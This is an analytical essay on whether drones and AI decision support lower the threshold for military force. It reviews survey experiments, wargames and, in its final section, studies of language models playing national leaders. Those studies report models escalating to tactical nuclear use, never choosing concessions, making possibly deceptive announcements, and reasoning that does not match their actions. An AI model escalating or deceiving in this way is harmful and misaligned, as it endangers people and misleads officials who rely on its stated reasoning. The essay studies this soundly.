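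Allison's case is October 1962, when the Kennedy administration discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy's advisers considered doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike on the missile sites and a naval blockade. A quick, limited strike was attractive at first. But the air force couldn't guarantee that it would destroy every missile, and removing the other means of retaliation as well would take at least 500 sorties (single flights by one aircraft). According to teaching notes on Allison's work from MIT OpenCourseWare, the air force offered no small strike, so the choice was between a blockade and a very large attack or invasion. Kennedy chose the blockade.

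People usually blame routines for pushing governments towards force, but in this case the lack of a limited air strike option helped to prevent it. Planning software that appeared able to find every missile and destroy it with a few aircraft would have added that option, whether or not it could actually do so.

It's hard to show that routine caused the gap. The air force may have offered no small strike because it had prepared only for big ones. Or a small strike may have been too risky, in which case ordinary cost-benefit reasoning explains the blockade just as well. Critics have challenged Allison's models on similar points. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the models' internal logic and concluded that they needed substantial reformulation. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, thought that the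 1999 edition of Allison's book left some of the conceptual problems unresolved and still didn't explain the crisis.

Routines also make action possible, and AI may well produce more of them. Lindsay (2023) argues that AI works best where institutions have already made the work regular, and expects armed forces that adopt it to become more institutionalised. If a unit's software needs a location, a category and a priority score for each case, the unit can easily record a weapons depot, but the form has no obvious place for the quarrel over grazing land between two clans that may be why the depot exists.

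Whoever designs that form, and whoever chooses which databases feed it, would help decide which options the leader sees. The leader may receive several such sets of options. Erskine and Miller note that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and think they will probably build separate AI systems and reach competing conclusions. A president could then pick whichever assessment supported a decision already made. The disagreement could instead reveal how uncertain the matter was, as two rival teams did for Bush on Al Kibar.

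### Counting what a unit already does well

In 1940, the sociologist Robert Merton described goal displacement, in which officials adopt a rule or measure as a means to an end, their superiors judge them by it, and in time they pursue it for its own sake.

Body counts in the Vietnam War are the standard example. American commanders hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam could replace them, so it made sense to record the number killed. But once headquarters judged officers by that number, officers had reasons to seek fights that would produce bodies, to exaggerate, and to count dead civilians as enemy soldiers. When the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed fellow army generals in 1974, only 2 percent called the body count a valid measure of progress. Even an honest count would not have measured what decided the war. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral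 and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) blames a theory of victory that made the body count an end in itself, while American leaders underestimated how long their opponents were willing to keep fighting.

The American military tried to measure political progress with its Hamlet Evaluation System, which scored villages on factors such as enemy presence and government control. Dorsey's history of military numbers, *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, reports that subjective entries and manipulated data undermined the scores. Adding a second number doesn't help much if the people who supply it are also evaluated by it.

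More recently, American forces set a number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a superior's approval for a strike. The number was meant as a safeguard that sent difficult decisions up the chain of command, and it did not affect how many deaths the law allowed. But Dorsey argues that a fixed figure anchors people's thinking, so harm below it comes to seem routine. The Pentagon had dropped the practice from its doctrine by 2018.

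Goal displacement mainly affects how much force a unit uses, since the unit must be fighting before anyone can count its kills. Competency traps, which Barbara Levitt and James March described in 1988, can also affect the decision to start fighting. In such a trap, an organisation gets good results from a method it knows, so it uses that method more, improves at it, and never practises another that would eventually have worked better.

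Suppose raids solve a smuggling case half the time. Talks solve 40 percent of cases when the staff are new to them, but each attempt adds 1.5 points, up to a ceiling of 70 percent. For the first seven attempts talks do worse than raids, and a commander who goes by recent results will drop them. If AI analysis raises the success rate of raids to 65 percent, talks do worse for the first seventeen attempts. Talks are still better in the long run, but the commander now has to accept worse results for much longer before finding that out. Something like this may explain why American SWAT teams, which police departments set up for hostage-takings and gun battles, moved on to other work.

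McCallion describes a similar pattern in American wars after the Cold War. The 1991 war against Iraq was quick and killed few Americans, and the bombing of Serbia in 1999 seemed to confirm that air power and precision weapons could replace ground troops. American leaders then relied on light forces to overthrow the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq. They succeeded easily, but had far too few soldiers for the occupations that followed. They had become very good at defeating governments and misjudged what would come next, although McCallion gives equal weight to their belief that the local people would welcome them.

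AI analysis would strengthen both tendencies by producing figures for some options but not others. A minister might read that a strike on the smugglers' depot has an 87 percent chance of success, would probably kill two civilians and could go ahead in four hours. Beneath it is a proposal for talks, which "may take some months". The strike is easier to defend in parliament and easier to report on afterwards; armed forces still publish strike totals as evidence of success. If the chance of success were 20 percent, however, the minister would have a better reason to reject the strike than to reject the talks, which have no figures attached.

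### Whether probabilities narrow the question

Renic's main argument is about how quantifying "success" changes its meaning. In the just war tradition, a body of ethical thought about when war is permissible, a government should fight only with a reasonable prospect of success and should avoid limited strikes that are likely to escalate. Both principles concern probabilities, so they seem well suited to AI. Renic grants that leaders have a dreadful record of overestimating their chances, and that software has no desire for revenge.

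But what counts as success differs from one war to the next. For Ukraine it might mean recovering Crimea, recovering only the land Russia has taken since 2022, or surviving as an independent state, and each has its own probability. Software can learn from the size of armies and budgets, but it can learn much less about morale or luck from past cases. Many experts who looked mainly at Russia's material strength in 2022 expected Ukraine to fall quickly.

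Renic uses NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya as an example of a good answer to a bad question. The alliance was always going to defeat Muammar Gaddafi's forces, and decision-support software would surely have predicted this. Libya then broke up among rival militias, and slave markets appeared on its coast. If the software had put the chance of military victory at 95 percent, and the chance of a stable government five years after that victory at 30 percent, the chance of achieving both would have been 28.5 percent. Leaders who asked only about the military campaign would have seen only the 95 percent figure.

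But NATO's leaders made this mistake without any such software, so Libya is good evidence that governments define success too narrowly, not that AI makes them do it more. Software that displayed the second figure alongside the first might have helped. Renic would reply that a figure for a "stable government" also hides a moral and political question about what kind of peace the Libyans were owed and what could be sacrificed for it. Renic also worries about action bias, the preference for doing something over doing nothing, which makes goalkeepers dive for penalties when they would often do better to stand still. An interface that keeps proposing actions could strengthen that preference. Renic recommends leaving slack in the process so that officials have time to argue about ends.

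Erskine and Miller set this beside Karina Vold's more hopeful article in the same journal issue. Vold starts from commanders' heavy reliance on intuition, especially when time is short. An American army handbook allows a commander in a great hurry to have the staff develop just one plan. Software could compare many plans against terrain, weather, enemy forces and the civilian population, and identify the few that deserve the staff's attention. It could diagram how each might unfold and run simulations that challenge the commander's assumptions. It could also alert people to their own fatigue. Vold recalls the advisers who crowded into the White House Situation Room on 12 September 2001, short of sleep and full of emotion.

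This argument is strong where the alternative is one exhausted general with one plan, but it is weaker on two points. Software that examines a hundred plans and displays the top three is still subject to the optimiser's curse. And the data that Vold considers easiest to obtain are maps, weather records and the state of a country's own forces, which describe how a military operation would go. Data about the people living in the area are harder to get, and none of these databases contain what an opponent would accept in a settlement.

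Vold also takes the mission as given, whereas Renic asks who chose it. Both could be right if software improves the military plans a leader sees while the case for non-military options is still as weak as before. Vold doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the risks, and neither article measures what leaders do with such advice.

### Testing the theories

Each theory implies something that simple cost-benefit reasoning does not.

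| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Garbage can | A plan that is ready for the meeting beats an equally good one that arrives a week later | Leaders wait until they have seen both |
| Routines | Cheaper force changes little until units have procedures for it, and then its use jumps | Use rises smoothly as costs fall |
| Goal displacement | Units fight differently when headquarters changes what it counts | Units fight the same way whatever headquarters counts |
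| Competency trap | Units keep using force where another method would work better once they had learned it | Units practise other methods while force still works fairly well |

Cost-benefit reasoning can explain some of these results. If waiting a week is dangerous, a sensible leader will take the plan that is ready. A police force that is good at raids really does find them easier than talking, so a researcher who calls this a trap must show how well the officers would have done at talking if they had practised it for years.

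The garbage can model is the loosest, because once a decision is known, a historian can nearly always find a solution that somebody had ready. The model fits either choice at Al Kibar, where bombers were available and Bush chose the UN Security Council, because the Council was also a ready-made procedure. The model favours force only if forceful solutions are more plentiful or arrive sooner than others. Because plans are dated, investigators with access to the files could check the timing by seeing how often a strike plan was older than the problem it was supposed to solve, though they'd have to allow for armed forces deliberately writing plans years in advance.

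## Experiments on drones: starting to use force, and what follows

Governments seldom disclose attacks they considered and dropped, so researchers run experiments with invented crises. They randomly assign people to groups, give each group the same story with a different weapon, and compare how many in each group would attack. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between groups must come from the weapon or from something readers assume because of it. Most of these experiments concern drones.

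### Three ways to attack one plant

The most direct test is an experiment by Lin-Greenberg (2019), *Remote Controlled Restraint*, with 78 American officers, mostly from the Air Force's staff colleges. He asked them to imagine planning operations for a regional command. A rival state had started to develop chemical weapons and had previously threatened to use them on its neighbours. Some officers read that the United States planned to destroy the production plant with special operations forces, others with manned bombers, and the rest with drones. In every version, the chance of an enemy attack on the American force was 50 percent and the likelihood of success was moderate. The officers then said whether they would advise launching the operation.

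Two of the 25 officers who read about a ground raid would launch it (8 percent), compared with 8 of 26 for bombers (31 percent) and 17 of 27 for drones (63 percent). The plant was equally dangerous in every version. Most officers would attack it with machines but not if they had to send people, which is what a lower threshold for force means.

The groups are too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The gap between drones and bombers is 32 points, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 58. It would not have been statistically significant if two of the officers who chose to launch the drones had answered the other way. The gap between drones and the ground raid is too wide to be explained by chance.

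Lin-Greenberg also asked the officers to explain their answers in a sentence or two. Nine of the 27 in the drone group mentioned the low risk to American forces, and nobody in the other groups did. Fifteen of the 25 in the ground group thought the raid too risky or too likely to fail, compared with 5 of the 27 in the drone group. One Air Force major who turned down the bombers suggested waiting, or using a drone or cruise missile instead. In this case a drone would add force, because the major would otherwise wait.

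Ten of the 27 still wouldn't launch the drones. Some doubted that drones could destroy the plant. Others feared that a failed attack would provoke the use of chemical weapons it was meant to prevent, a risk that removing the pilot does not reduce.

The result was different when 303 members of the public read the same story online. About 61 percent of the group considering the ground raid would launch it, compared with 52 percent for the bombers and 57 percent for the drones, and the differences were not statistically significant. In every group the most common reason was security. Lin-Greenberg suggests that people may have felt strongly about chemical weapons, lacked the knowledge to compare the risks, or not wanted to seem callous. They also would not have to answer for a failure, as officers would.

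He then tried a question he thought more natural for civilians, who never order attacks but often have opinions about them. A new sample of 1,609 adults read about the same mission and rated the government's plan on a five-point scale. This time the story also gave the mission either a high or a low likelihood of success.

| Planned force | Officers who would launch | Public who would launch | Public approving, success unlikely | Public approving, success likely |
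|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | 8% | 61% | 16% | 53% |
| Manned aircraft | 31% | 52% | 20% | 61% |
| Drones | 63% | 57% | 40% | 77% |

Replacing ground troops with drones raised approval by about 24 points, while raising the likelihood of success from low to high added between 37 and 41 points. More people approved of a ground raid that would probably work than of a drone strike that would probably fail. The comparison depends on what readers understood by "high" and "low", and the chances of success are seldom so clearly labeled in a real crisis. Still, the results suggest that AI analysis, although it can't take a crew out of an aircraft, might influence opinion most by giving a government a forecast that an attack will probably succeed.

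Chance alone can't explain why the weapon mattered to the public in the second experiment but not in the first. The first was large enough to rule out a 24-point advantage for drones over ground troops, since its margin of error allows at most about 10 points. The difference in wording may explain it. People may think better of a government that sends drones without being any more willing to support an attack.

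### Whether people forget the alternatives

Other experiments on the American public found that drones had modest effects on support for using force. For *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) wrote fictional news stories about a planned American attack on al Qaeda bases in Yemen. The attackers were drones, manned aircraft or paratroopers, depending on the story. A representative sample of 1,000 American adults read the stories, as did 1,202 adults from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Both samples supported drone strikes somewhat more than an attack by paratroopers. In the representative sample, the odds of giving the plan the strongest possible support were 28 percent lower for paratroopers than for drones. Support did not differ significantly between drones and manned aircraft in either sample.

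Readers expected more American casualties from the paratroopers, but about the same success and number of civilian deaths whatever the weapon. They saw the advantage of drones as the safety of American personnel rather than precision. Readers of the drone story were told that no Americans would be at risk, which might have produced the result by itself, but a separate experiment that did not mention casualties found a similar pattern. Walsh and Schulzke think Americans already regard air war as nearly safe, after decades in which few enemies could shoot down their aircraft. If so, the public's threshold for supporting force fell before armed drones arrived.

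The purpose of the attack mattered more than whether it used drones or ground troops. Another experiment, which had twelve versions, described a US attack meant to stop terrorists, prevent Yemen from firing on oil tankers, save a friendly government from rebels or protect ethnic minorities from the army. Ground troops sent against terrorists had more support than drones sent for any other purpose. Drones were still more popular than ground troops for every purpose. Reading about ground troops instead of drones made people about half as much less likely to agree with an attack on terrorists as with the other attacks, where the drop was 15 to 20 percent. The smaller drop for counterterrorism fits the bargaining model's prediction that cheaper force should matter most where the stakes are small.

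The moral hazard argument is that people will stop asking whether force is necessary when the attacker loses little by using it. This is a stronger claim than that people prefer safe weapons. Walsh and Schulzke built their test on work by Aaron Hoffman and colleagues, who had found that most experiments exaggerate support for force because they never mention an alternative, so participants assume that the government has already tried everything else.

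In the test, American forces planned to help Iraqi troops hold a strategically important bridge against militants, using drones, manned aircraft or ground troops, depending on the version. Half of the readers learned that the secretary of defense had found the decision easy because the alternatives, dropping weapons to the Iraqi troops and flying in more Iraqi troops, were unlikely to work. The other half learned that the decision had been difficult because the alternatives were likely to work. If the moral hazard argument is right, good alternatives should reduce support for sending ground troops but have little effect on support for using drones.

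Good alternatives reduced support for all three, so people who read the drone story still considered other ways to hold the bridge. The odds of stronger support fell by about 55 percent for ground troops, 37 percent for aircraft and 49 percent for drones. In Walsh and Schulzke's simpler summary, people who knew of a good alternative were 10 to 20 percent less likely to support the attack, whatever the weapon.

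There were about 380 people for each weapon, enough to detect a large moral hazard but not a small one. The difference between 49 and 55 percent is within sampling error, and a somewhat bigger one would have been too. The test is also limited as evidence about starting wars, because the war in Iraq was already under way and the alternatives were forms of military help, not talks or waiting.

The test also compares good alternatives with bad ones for each weapon separately, but the threshold for force depends on how the weapons compare. Suppose good alternatives cut support for a ground attack from 50 to 35 percent, and support for a drone strike from 65 to 50 percent. People would be giving the alternatives equal weight in both cases, but half of them would still support a drone strike that wasn't needed. So the experiment is good evidence that cheap force doesn't make people careless about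 alternatives, but the threshold can fall even when people weigh alternatives just as carefully. The experiment also tested only the public, while Kaag and Kreps aimed much of their argument at officials.

### What the weapon tells people about the war

In all these stories, the weapon could also change what readers believe about the conflict. If the government is sending drones, a reader may guess that the enemy is too dangerous for soldiers to approach. A reader who learns of paratroopers may picture a different enemy and a different war. Researchers would then attribute the whole difference between the two groups to the weapon, even if these beliefs caused part of it. The experiment would lack what methodologists call information equivalence, which means that changing one detail of a story does not change what readers believe about the rest.

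McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, returned to Walsh's earlier design to deal with this. They ran three new experiments in which readers believed that the weather had settled the choice between drones and ground troops, so the choice gave no clue to how dangerous the enemy was or how much the government cared about the outcome. Support for the attack no longer differed between drones and ground troops. FORRT's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists this as a failed replication. But the new experiments changed the design, so they mainly show that the earlier effect depended on what readers inferred from the choice of weapon.

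That inference may still matter in politics, because leaders do choose weapons to suit the conflict and voters do draw conclusions from the choice. A president who wants to know how the public will react to the announcement of a drone strike may learn more from the original experiments. The weather experiments are a better test of whether a safer weapon by itself lowers the public's threshold for using force, and they found that it does not.

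The officers' answers are less affected by this problem, because Lin-Greenberg told them the target, the chance of enemy attack and the likelihood of success. They could still have guessed at other details. A planner who reads that commandos are going in, for example, may infer that bombs can't reach the plant. The weather experiments measured popular support, so they don't overturn the officers' 8, 31 and 63 percent. The clearest sign that drones lower the threshold for using force comes from these 78 professional officers, even though much of the worry about drones is that voters will stop restraining their governments.

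### When somebody loses an aircraft

Lin-Greenberg expected drones to make governments more willing to start operations but less likely to retaliate after losing an aircraft. He tested the second expectation on the same officers and the large public sample. In this scenario, a rival shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in international airspace. The aircraft was either a Global Hawk drone or a U-2 whose pilot died, was captured or got home. Respondents chose among no action, a diplomatic protest, sanctions, a show of force and a limited air strike on the missile site.

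| What the rival shot down | Officers choosing a show of force or a strike | Public choosing a show of force or a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Manned aircraft, pilot killed | 81% | 48% |
| Manned aircraft, pilot captured | 68% | 48% |
| Manned aircraft, pilot rescued | 53% | 35% |
| Drone | 37% | 16% |

The public figures are for a militarily strong rival, the kind described in the officers' version. In both samples, fewer people wanted a military response after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued. Lin-Greenberg takes this to mean that people see drones and crewed aircraft as different kinds of weapon, and that deaths alone don't explain the difference in response. The evidence for this among the officers is thin, because each group had 19 people and the gap between "rescued" and "drone" amounts to three of them. The gap in the public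 sample is much firmer, with about 200 people in each group.

He also reversed the roles in a scenario where an armed enemy aircraft approached a base used by American forces and ignored radio calls. Of the officers, 51 percent would shoot it down when it was a Shahed 129 drone, but only 10 percent when it was a manned Su-25 attack jet. Among the public, the figures were 36 and 9 percent. Some officers reasoned that destroying a machine would send a message without killing anyone. Those who faced the manned aircraft more often looked for innocent explanations, such as a broken radio.

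In November 2017 Lin-Greenberg ran wargames in which seven teams of military and civilian security professionals debated a crisis between two invented countries, Dakastan (an American partner) and Katunia, and recommended their own plans. Each team had 30 minutes for each problem while observers took notes. When asked to photograph a suspected training camp, six teams sent only a Predator drone. The seventh added a manned aircraft after a Special Forces veteran argued that pilots notice things a camera misses. Because the teams had to send something, their choices show which aircraft they preferred, but not whether drones made them more willing to act.

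When Katunia then shot down an American aircraft, the four teams that lost a Predator joked about it. None of them carried out a strike, though one agreed to destroy the missile site before settling for a show of force. The three teams that lost a plane with four crew members were angry. Two planned retaliatory strikes, and the third planned to strike only forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies. These teams still tried to limit the damage, for instance by aiming at hangars to avoid killing people.

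When the intruder was a drone, most teams again launched fighters first but tended to skip steps such as warning shots. A fighter pilot on one team pointed out that warning shots are wasted on an aircraft with nobody inside to see them. So an incident with a drone may lead to shooting sooner for a practical reason, regardless of how people value a machine.

### Real shootdowns

Two incidents between Turkey and Russia provide a natural comparison. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed over its border, and Russia denied having lost an aircraft. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet and the pilot died. Russia then bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, struck a Turkish supply convoy and imposed sanctions. The comparison is imperfect because Russia also saw the second incident as a repeat offence.

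Iran's flights into Pakistan in 2017 fit all of Lin-Greenberg's expectations. Iran had hundreds of manned aircraft but had rarely violated Pakistan's airspace. After it built up a fleet of drones, it did so several times in one year. Pakistani fighters shot down one of the drones that June, and Iran said nothing in public. Drones seem to have made both sides more willing to act, but the loss of one did not lead to escalation.

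Lin-Greenberg's Cold War evidence comes from declassified records of American reconnaissance around Cuba, North Korea and China. Between 1950 and 1960, communist air defences shot down at least seven American reconnaissance aircraft, killing 76 people. After North Korea shot down a Navy plane in 1969, the United States mobilised forces on a large scale. It generally refused to admit losing drones, even after its rivals had paraded the wreckage through their capitals. But most of the escalation after manned losses went no further than strongly worded protests, so using drones usually avoided a diplomatic row and only occasionally a real danger of war.

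These records also show that officials hesitated to use drones, even when this made missions cheaper. They worried that drones would bring back poorer intelligence, that the enemy would shoot down more of them, or that the wreckage would reveal secret equipment.

The Cold War cases have the selection problem that McDonald and Walsh tried to remove by using the weather. Planners sent drones where they expected to lose aircraft or wanted to be able to deny the mission, so a quiet response to a lost drone may reflect the mission rather than the drone. The laboratory experiments avoid this problem by keeping the mission the same, so together the experiments and cases are stronger evidence than either alone.

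Lin-Greenberg's other set of cases is Israeli. Israel has flown military drones since the 1960s, and in recent years it has carried out a long series of limited operations that it calls the campaign between wars. In February 2018 Syrian fire brought down an Israeli F-16. The pilot survived, and Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences, according to Alnajar, who reviewed Lin-Greenberg's later book. This is a violent real-world example of the laboratory finding on rescued pilots. However, the fighting that day had begun when an Iranian drone crossed into Israel, so an incident that starts with an unmanned aircraft can soon involve manned ones.

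### More often, but milder

In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) develops this work into a general claim that drones make military confrontations more frequent but less likely to grow into wider conflicts. Besides the milder response to a lost drone, he describes two more mechanisms. Drones gather intelligence that may head off a dangerous confrontation, and an attack by a drone is less of an insult to the target's honour. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he gives the example of the U-2 that the Soviet Union shot down in 1960. The capture of its pilot, Gary Powers, wrecked a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev. If the U-2 had been a drone, he thinks, both governments would probably have kept quiet and met as planned.

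He doesn't claim that drones prevent war, and he accepts that leaders who see them as cheap may get into more confrontations. The publisher's summary claims that the findings "prove conclusively" that drones are far less destabilising than people think. Seven survey experiments, wargames with 28 people and case histories of two countries are too little evidence to prove that conclusively.

Alnajar objects that the book gives no overall conclusion about total violence. More frequent use of force would increase it and less escalation would reduce it, and the result might be a great deal more low-level fighting. The evidence also comes from individual incidents, while the policy advice is about whole conflicts.

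The officers' answers from 2018 allow a rough version of the calculation. For 100 hypothetical crises in which a government could send aircraft over a rival's territory, the table multiplies the share of officers who would launch, the share who would shoot down an intruder, and the share who would answer the loss with a show of force or a strike. For manned aircraft, it assumes that the pilot dies.

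| | Manned aircraft | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Missions launched | 31 | 63 |
| Aircraft shot down | 3 | 32 |
| Military responses to the loss | 3 | 12 |

Each lost drone provokes less than half as much military response as each lost pilot. But drones fly twice as often as manned aircraft, and defenders are five times as likely to shoot at them, so drones lead to about four times as many military responses overall. Counting only air strikes, the totals are about 2 for manned aircraft and 7 for drones.

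The calculation is crude. It combines answers about three unrelated stories, all from the same small group of officers. In the wargames, none of the four teams that lost a drone struck back, and using that rate would remove every air strike after a drone loss from the calculation. But none out of four might also occur if the true rate were nearly half. The calculation also leaves out deaths. Three pilots die with manned aircraft and none with drones, but about 30 missions get through in either case (28 with manned aircraft and 31 with drones), and their targets may have people inside. The calculation does show that milder responses to each incident are compatible with more escalation overall, and that the defender's readiness to shoot matters as much as the attacker's restraint.

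Alnajar also points to Lin-Greenberg's concession that drones "reduce the bargaining range in which rivals can find peaceful negotiated settlements". Three pages later, Lin-Greenberg suggests reconsidering restrictions on drone exports without repeating that concession among his caveats. In Fearon's model, a narrower range doesn't cause war by itself, but it leaves less room for error when the two sides misjudge each other. Selling drones to more governments would spread that risk.

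The book's systematic cases stop in May 2022, so they leave out most of the 2024 war between Israel and Hezbollah and Russia's bombardment of Ukrainian cities with Shahed drones. The book gives one sentence to Iran's barrage of drones and missiles in April 2024. Lin-Greenberg limits his main claim to crises short of war, so the bombardment of Ukraine doesn't contradict it. The Iranian barrage is a harder case because it was an open attack by one state on another, and a theory that drones keep confrontations small should account for it.

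### Threats that nobody needs to carry out

Cheap force might reduce the number of attacks if a government with drones can get its way by threatening to use them. Zegart argues that such threats can be credible, and her evidence is a survey of 259 foreign military officers she conducted between 2015 and 2017. Stanford News describes them as highly experienced and says they were taking classes at the National Defense University and the Naval War College in the United States. They are more like the people such threats are meant to influence than the American public is.

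Besides the staying power of drones, she stresses that the target can expect precise punishment and loses much more than the sender. The next-generation drones she describes, essentially fighter jets without pilots, were still in development, so the officers were judging a weapon nobody had yet faced. They were also judging it in a classroom, not as members of a government that would have to give up territory or a weapons programme. Their opinions are better evidence of what professional soldiers find believable than of what makes a government give in.

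Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest a problem with Zegart's argument. Four of the seven teams thought that Katunia would be more likely to shoot down a drone than a manned aircraft, and one participant expected the United States to "let it slide" if that happened. If opponents reason the same way, they can test a threat made with drones at little risk. A drone over a border is not equivalent to the American troops in Cold War Germany, because an opponent can destroy it without killing anyone. Zegart would answer that the threat comes from the hundred drones that would follow the first. That may hold when a rich country bombs a poor one, but it is less plausible when the target can shoot down drones as fast as they arrive.

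### From officers and voters to leaders

The presidents and ministers who make the most important decisions did not take part in these experiments. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges this and gives two reasons why the officers' choices still matter. Staff officers choose which aircraft to send, and a shootdown can then force their superiors to make a decision. Some of these officers will also advise leaders later in their careers.

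The officers and the public disagreed so much that it matters which group a leader resembles. Eight percent of the officers would send troops to attack the chemical plant, compared with 61 percent of the civilians. A president is a civilian briefed by officers, and could think like either group. If presidents think like the officers, taking crews out of danger could greatly increase the number of attacks. If they think like the public, many of those attacks would happen anyway, and drones would mainly replace troops.

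The public's influence on leaders is limited too. Walsh and Schulzke note that a modest gain in support can be decisive only when opinion is closely divided. More than 70 percent of Americans consistently backed the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the Bush administration did not need drones to win their support. A government that keeps its drone strikes secret may not need public support at all.

In the stories, people also respond to a finished proposal. In a real crisis, somebody first has to decide that an attack is worth proposing, and the officers' answers suggest that drones could make the most difference at this stage. Staff who would never have proposed a commando raid to the minister might propose a drone strike, so the minister would consider an attack that staff would previously have ruled out. An experiment with one proposal can't test whether this happens, or show how a leader would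 choose among twenty.

The stories also don't measure how much force people would use, because each covers a single attack on a plant, base or bridge. A drone campaign consists of hundreds of such decisions, and people who have approved a first strike may find the next one easier, or may tire of strikes once they see the results.

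## Experiments with AI as adviser on force

Software that drafts and ranks a leader's options could lower the threshold for using force if it tends to recommend force and people follow its advice. Researchers have tested these two conditions separately. They have mostly used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to study what AI recommends, and they have recruited cadets, soldiers and officers to study whether people follow it.

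Researchers can't yet study real governments instead of running experiments. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, know of no state that uses AI decision support directly in choosing whether to go to war, although AI already affects such choices through intelligence analysis.

### What tips the advice towards war

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) cast GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the leader of a nuclear-armed power and asked it to rate, from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely), whether it would order an invasion within a month. The five scenarios resembled crises such as Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022. Each listed seven conditions that could be favourable or unfavourable, giving 128 combinations per scenario and 640 in all. Chupilkin ran every combination 100 times because the model's answers vary between runs.

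The average answer was 35, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50. High domestic support (65 percent of the public instead of 25) raised the average by 26 points, and a high probability of victory (at least 70 percent instead of at most 30) raised it by 23. International condemnation lowered it by 9 points, military deaths by 8, economic damage by 7 and civilian deaths by 6.

The costs carried real weight only when war already looked attractive. The table shows how many points each one took off the score.

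| Cost | Low domestic support | High domestic support | Victory unlikely | Victory likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International condemnation | 6 | 12 | 4 | 14 |
| Military deaths | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Economic damage | 4 | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| Civilian deaths | 4 | 7 | 3 | 8 |

Chupilkin contrasts this with the common view that human leaders worry less about casualties when the public supports a war. The pattern may arise partly because the score is already near the bottom when support or the odds are poor, so costs can't lower it much further.

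The ranking of the conditions also depends on how much Chupilkin varied each one. The chance of victory rose from 30 percent or less to 70 percent or more, while civilian deaths only doubled, from 5,000 to 10,000. An increase from 500 to 50,000 might have had a much larger effect.

The result matters for the hypothesis because planning software would supply the probability of victory. Forecasts of this kind also swayed the public in Lin-Greenberg's experiment. The plan that looks best among many tends to have an overestimated probability of victory.

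Chupilkin repeated the Ukraine-like scenario with four other models and calls the results consistent. Their average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a wider gap than any single condition produced. Claude's score fell by 8 points when victory was likely. A ministry's choice of supplier could affect the advice it gets more than the facts it enters do.

### Crises that unfold over many turns

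Chupilkin's models answered one question about one plan. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran a longer test, in which five models played eight invented countries through a 14-day crisis. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not had the usual training to give answers people prefer.

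Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tried to reduce escalation in such a game. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be harder to restrain. They varied its temperature, which controls how random the output is, and separately added instructions of fewer than 50 words. An action such as opening peace talks scores −2, and a nuclear strike scores 60.

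| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Added a short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Told to balance its goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Told to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Making the model write out a plan for avoiding escalation reduced escalation far more than telling it about escalation, which had little effect. When the model had to write a plan, the countries took no nuclear action. They still escalated over the 14 days, but their escalation score on the final day was about 40 percent lower.

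Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. But they tested one model in ten games per condition, and they did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. If a sentence or two can halve the escalation, a planner who wants bolder options can probably get them just as easily, though nobody tested this.

They also summarise a 2025 study in which Benjamin Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 foreign-policy scenarios. The models made more aggressive choices when they played the United States or Britain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet escalated far less than a small Llama model, yet it was the most likely to invade of the five models Chupilkin tested. So how hawkish a model looks can depend on the questions it is given.

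The problem persists in newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, and could lie. The game occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate accidents.

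Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's less severe choices to it. Eight of the 30 available actions conceded something to the other side, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 7 percent of choices.

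GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in open-ended games and in all eight of its appearances in games with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign on the next, just before the deadline. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not be the whole explanation. Many real crises do have deadlines. At Al Kibar, for example, any attack had to come before the reactor was running.

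The models' written reasoning did not reliably predict what they would do. Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks" of escalation and, on the same turn, threatened a strategic nuclear strike. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real attack, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make another threat. An official who read such an analysis could mistake its caveats for a sign that the model would act cautiously.

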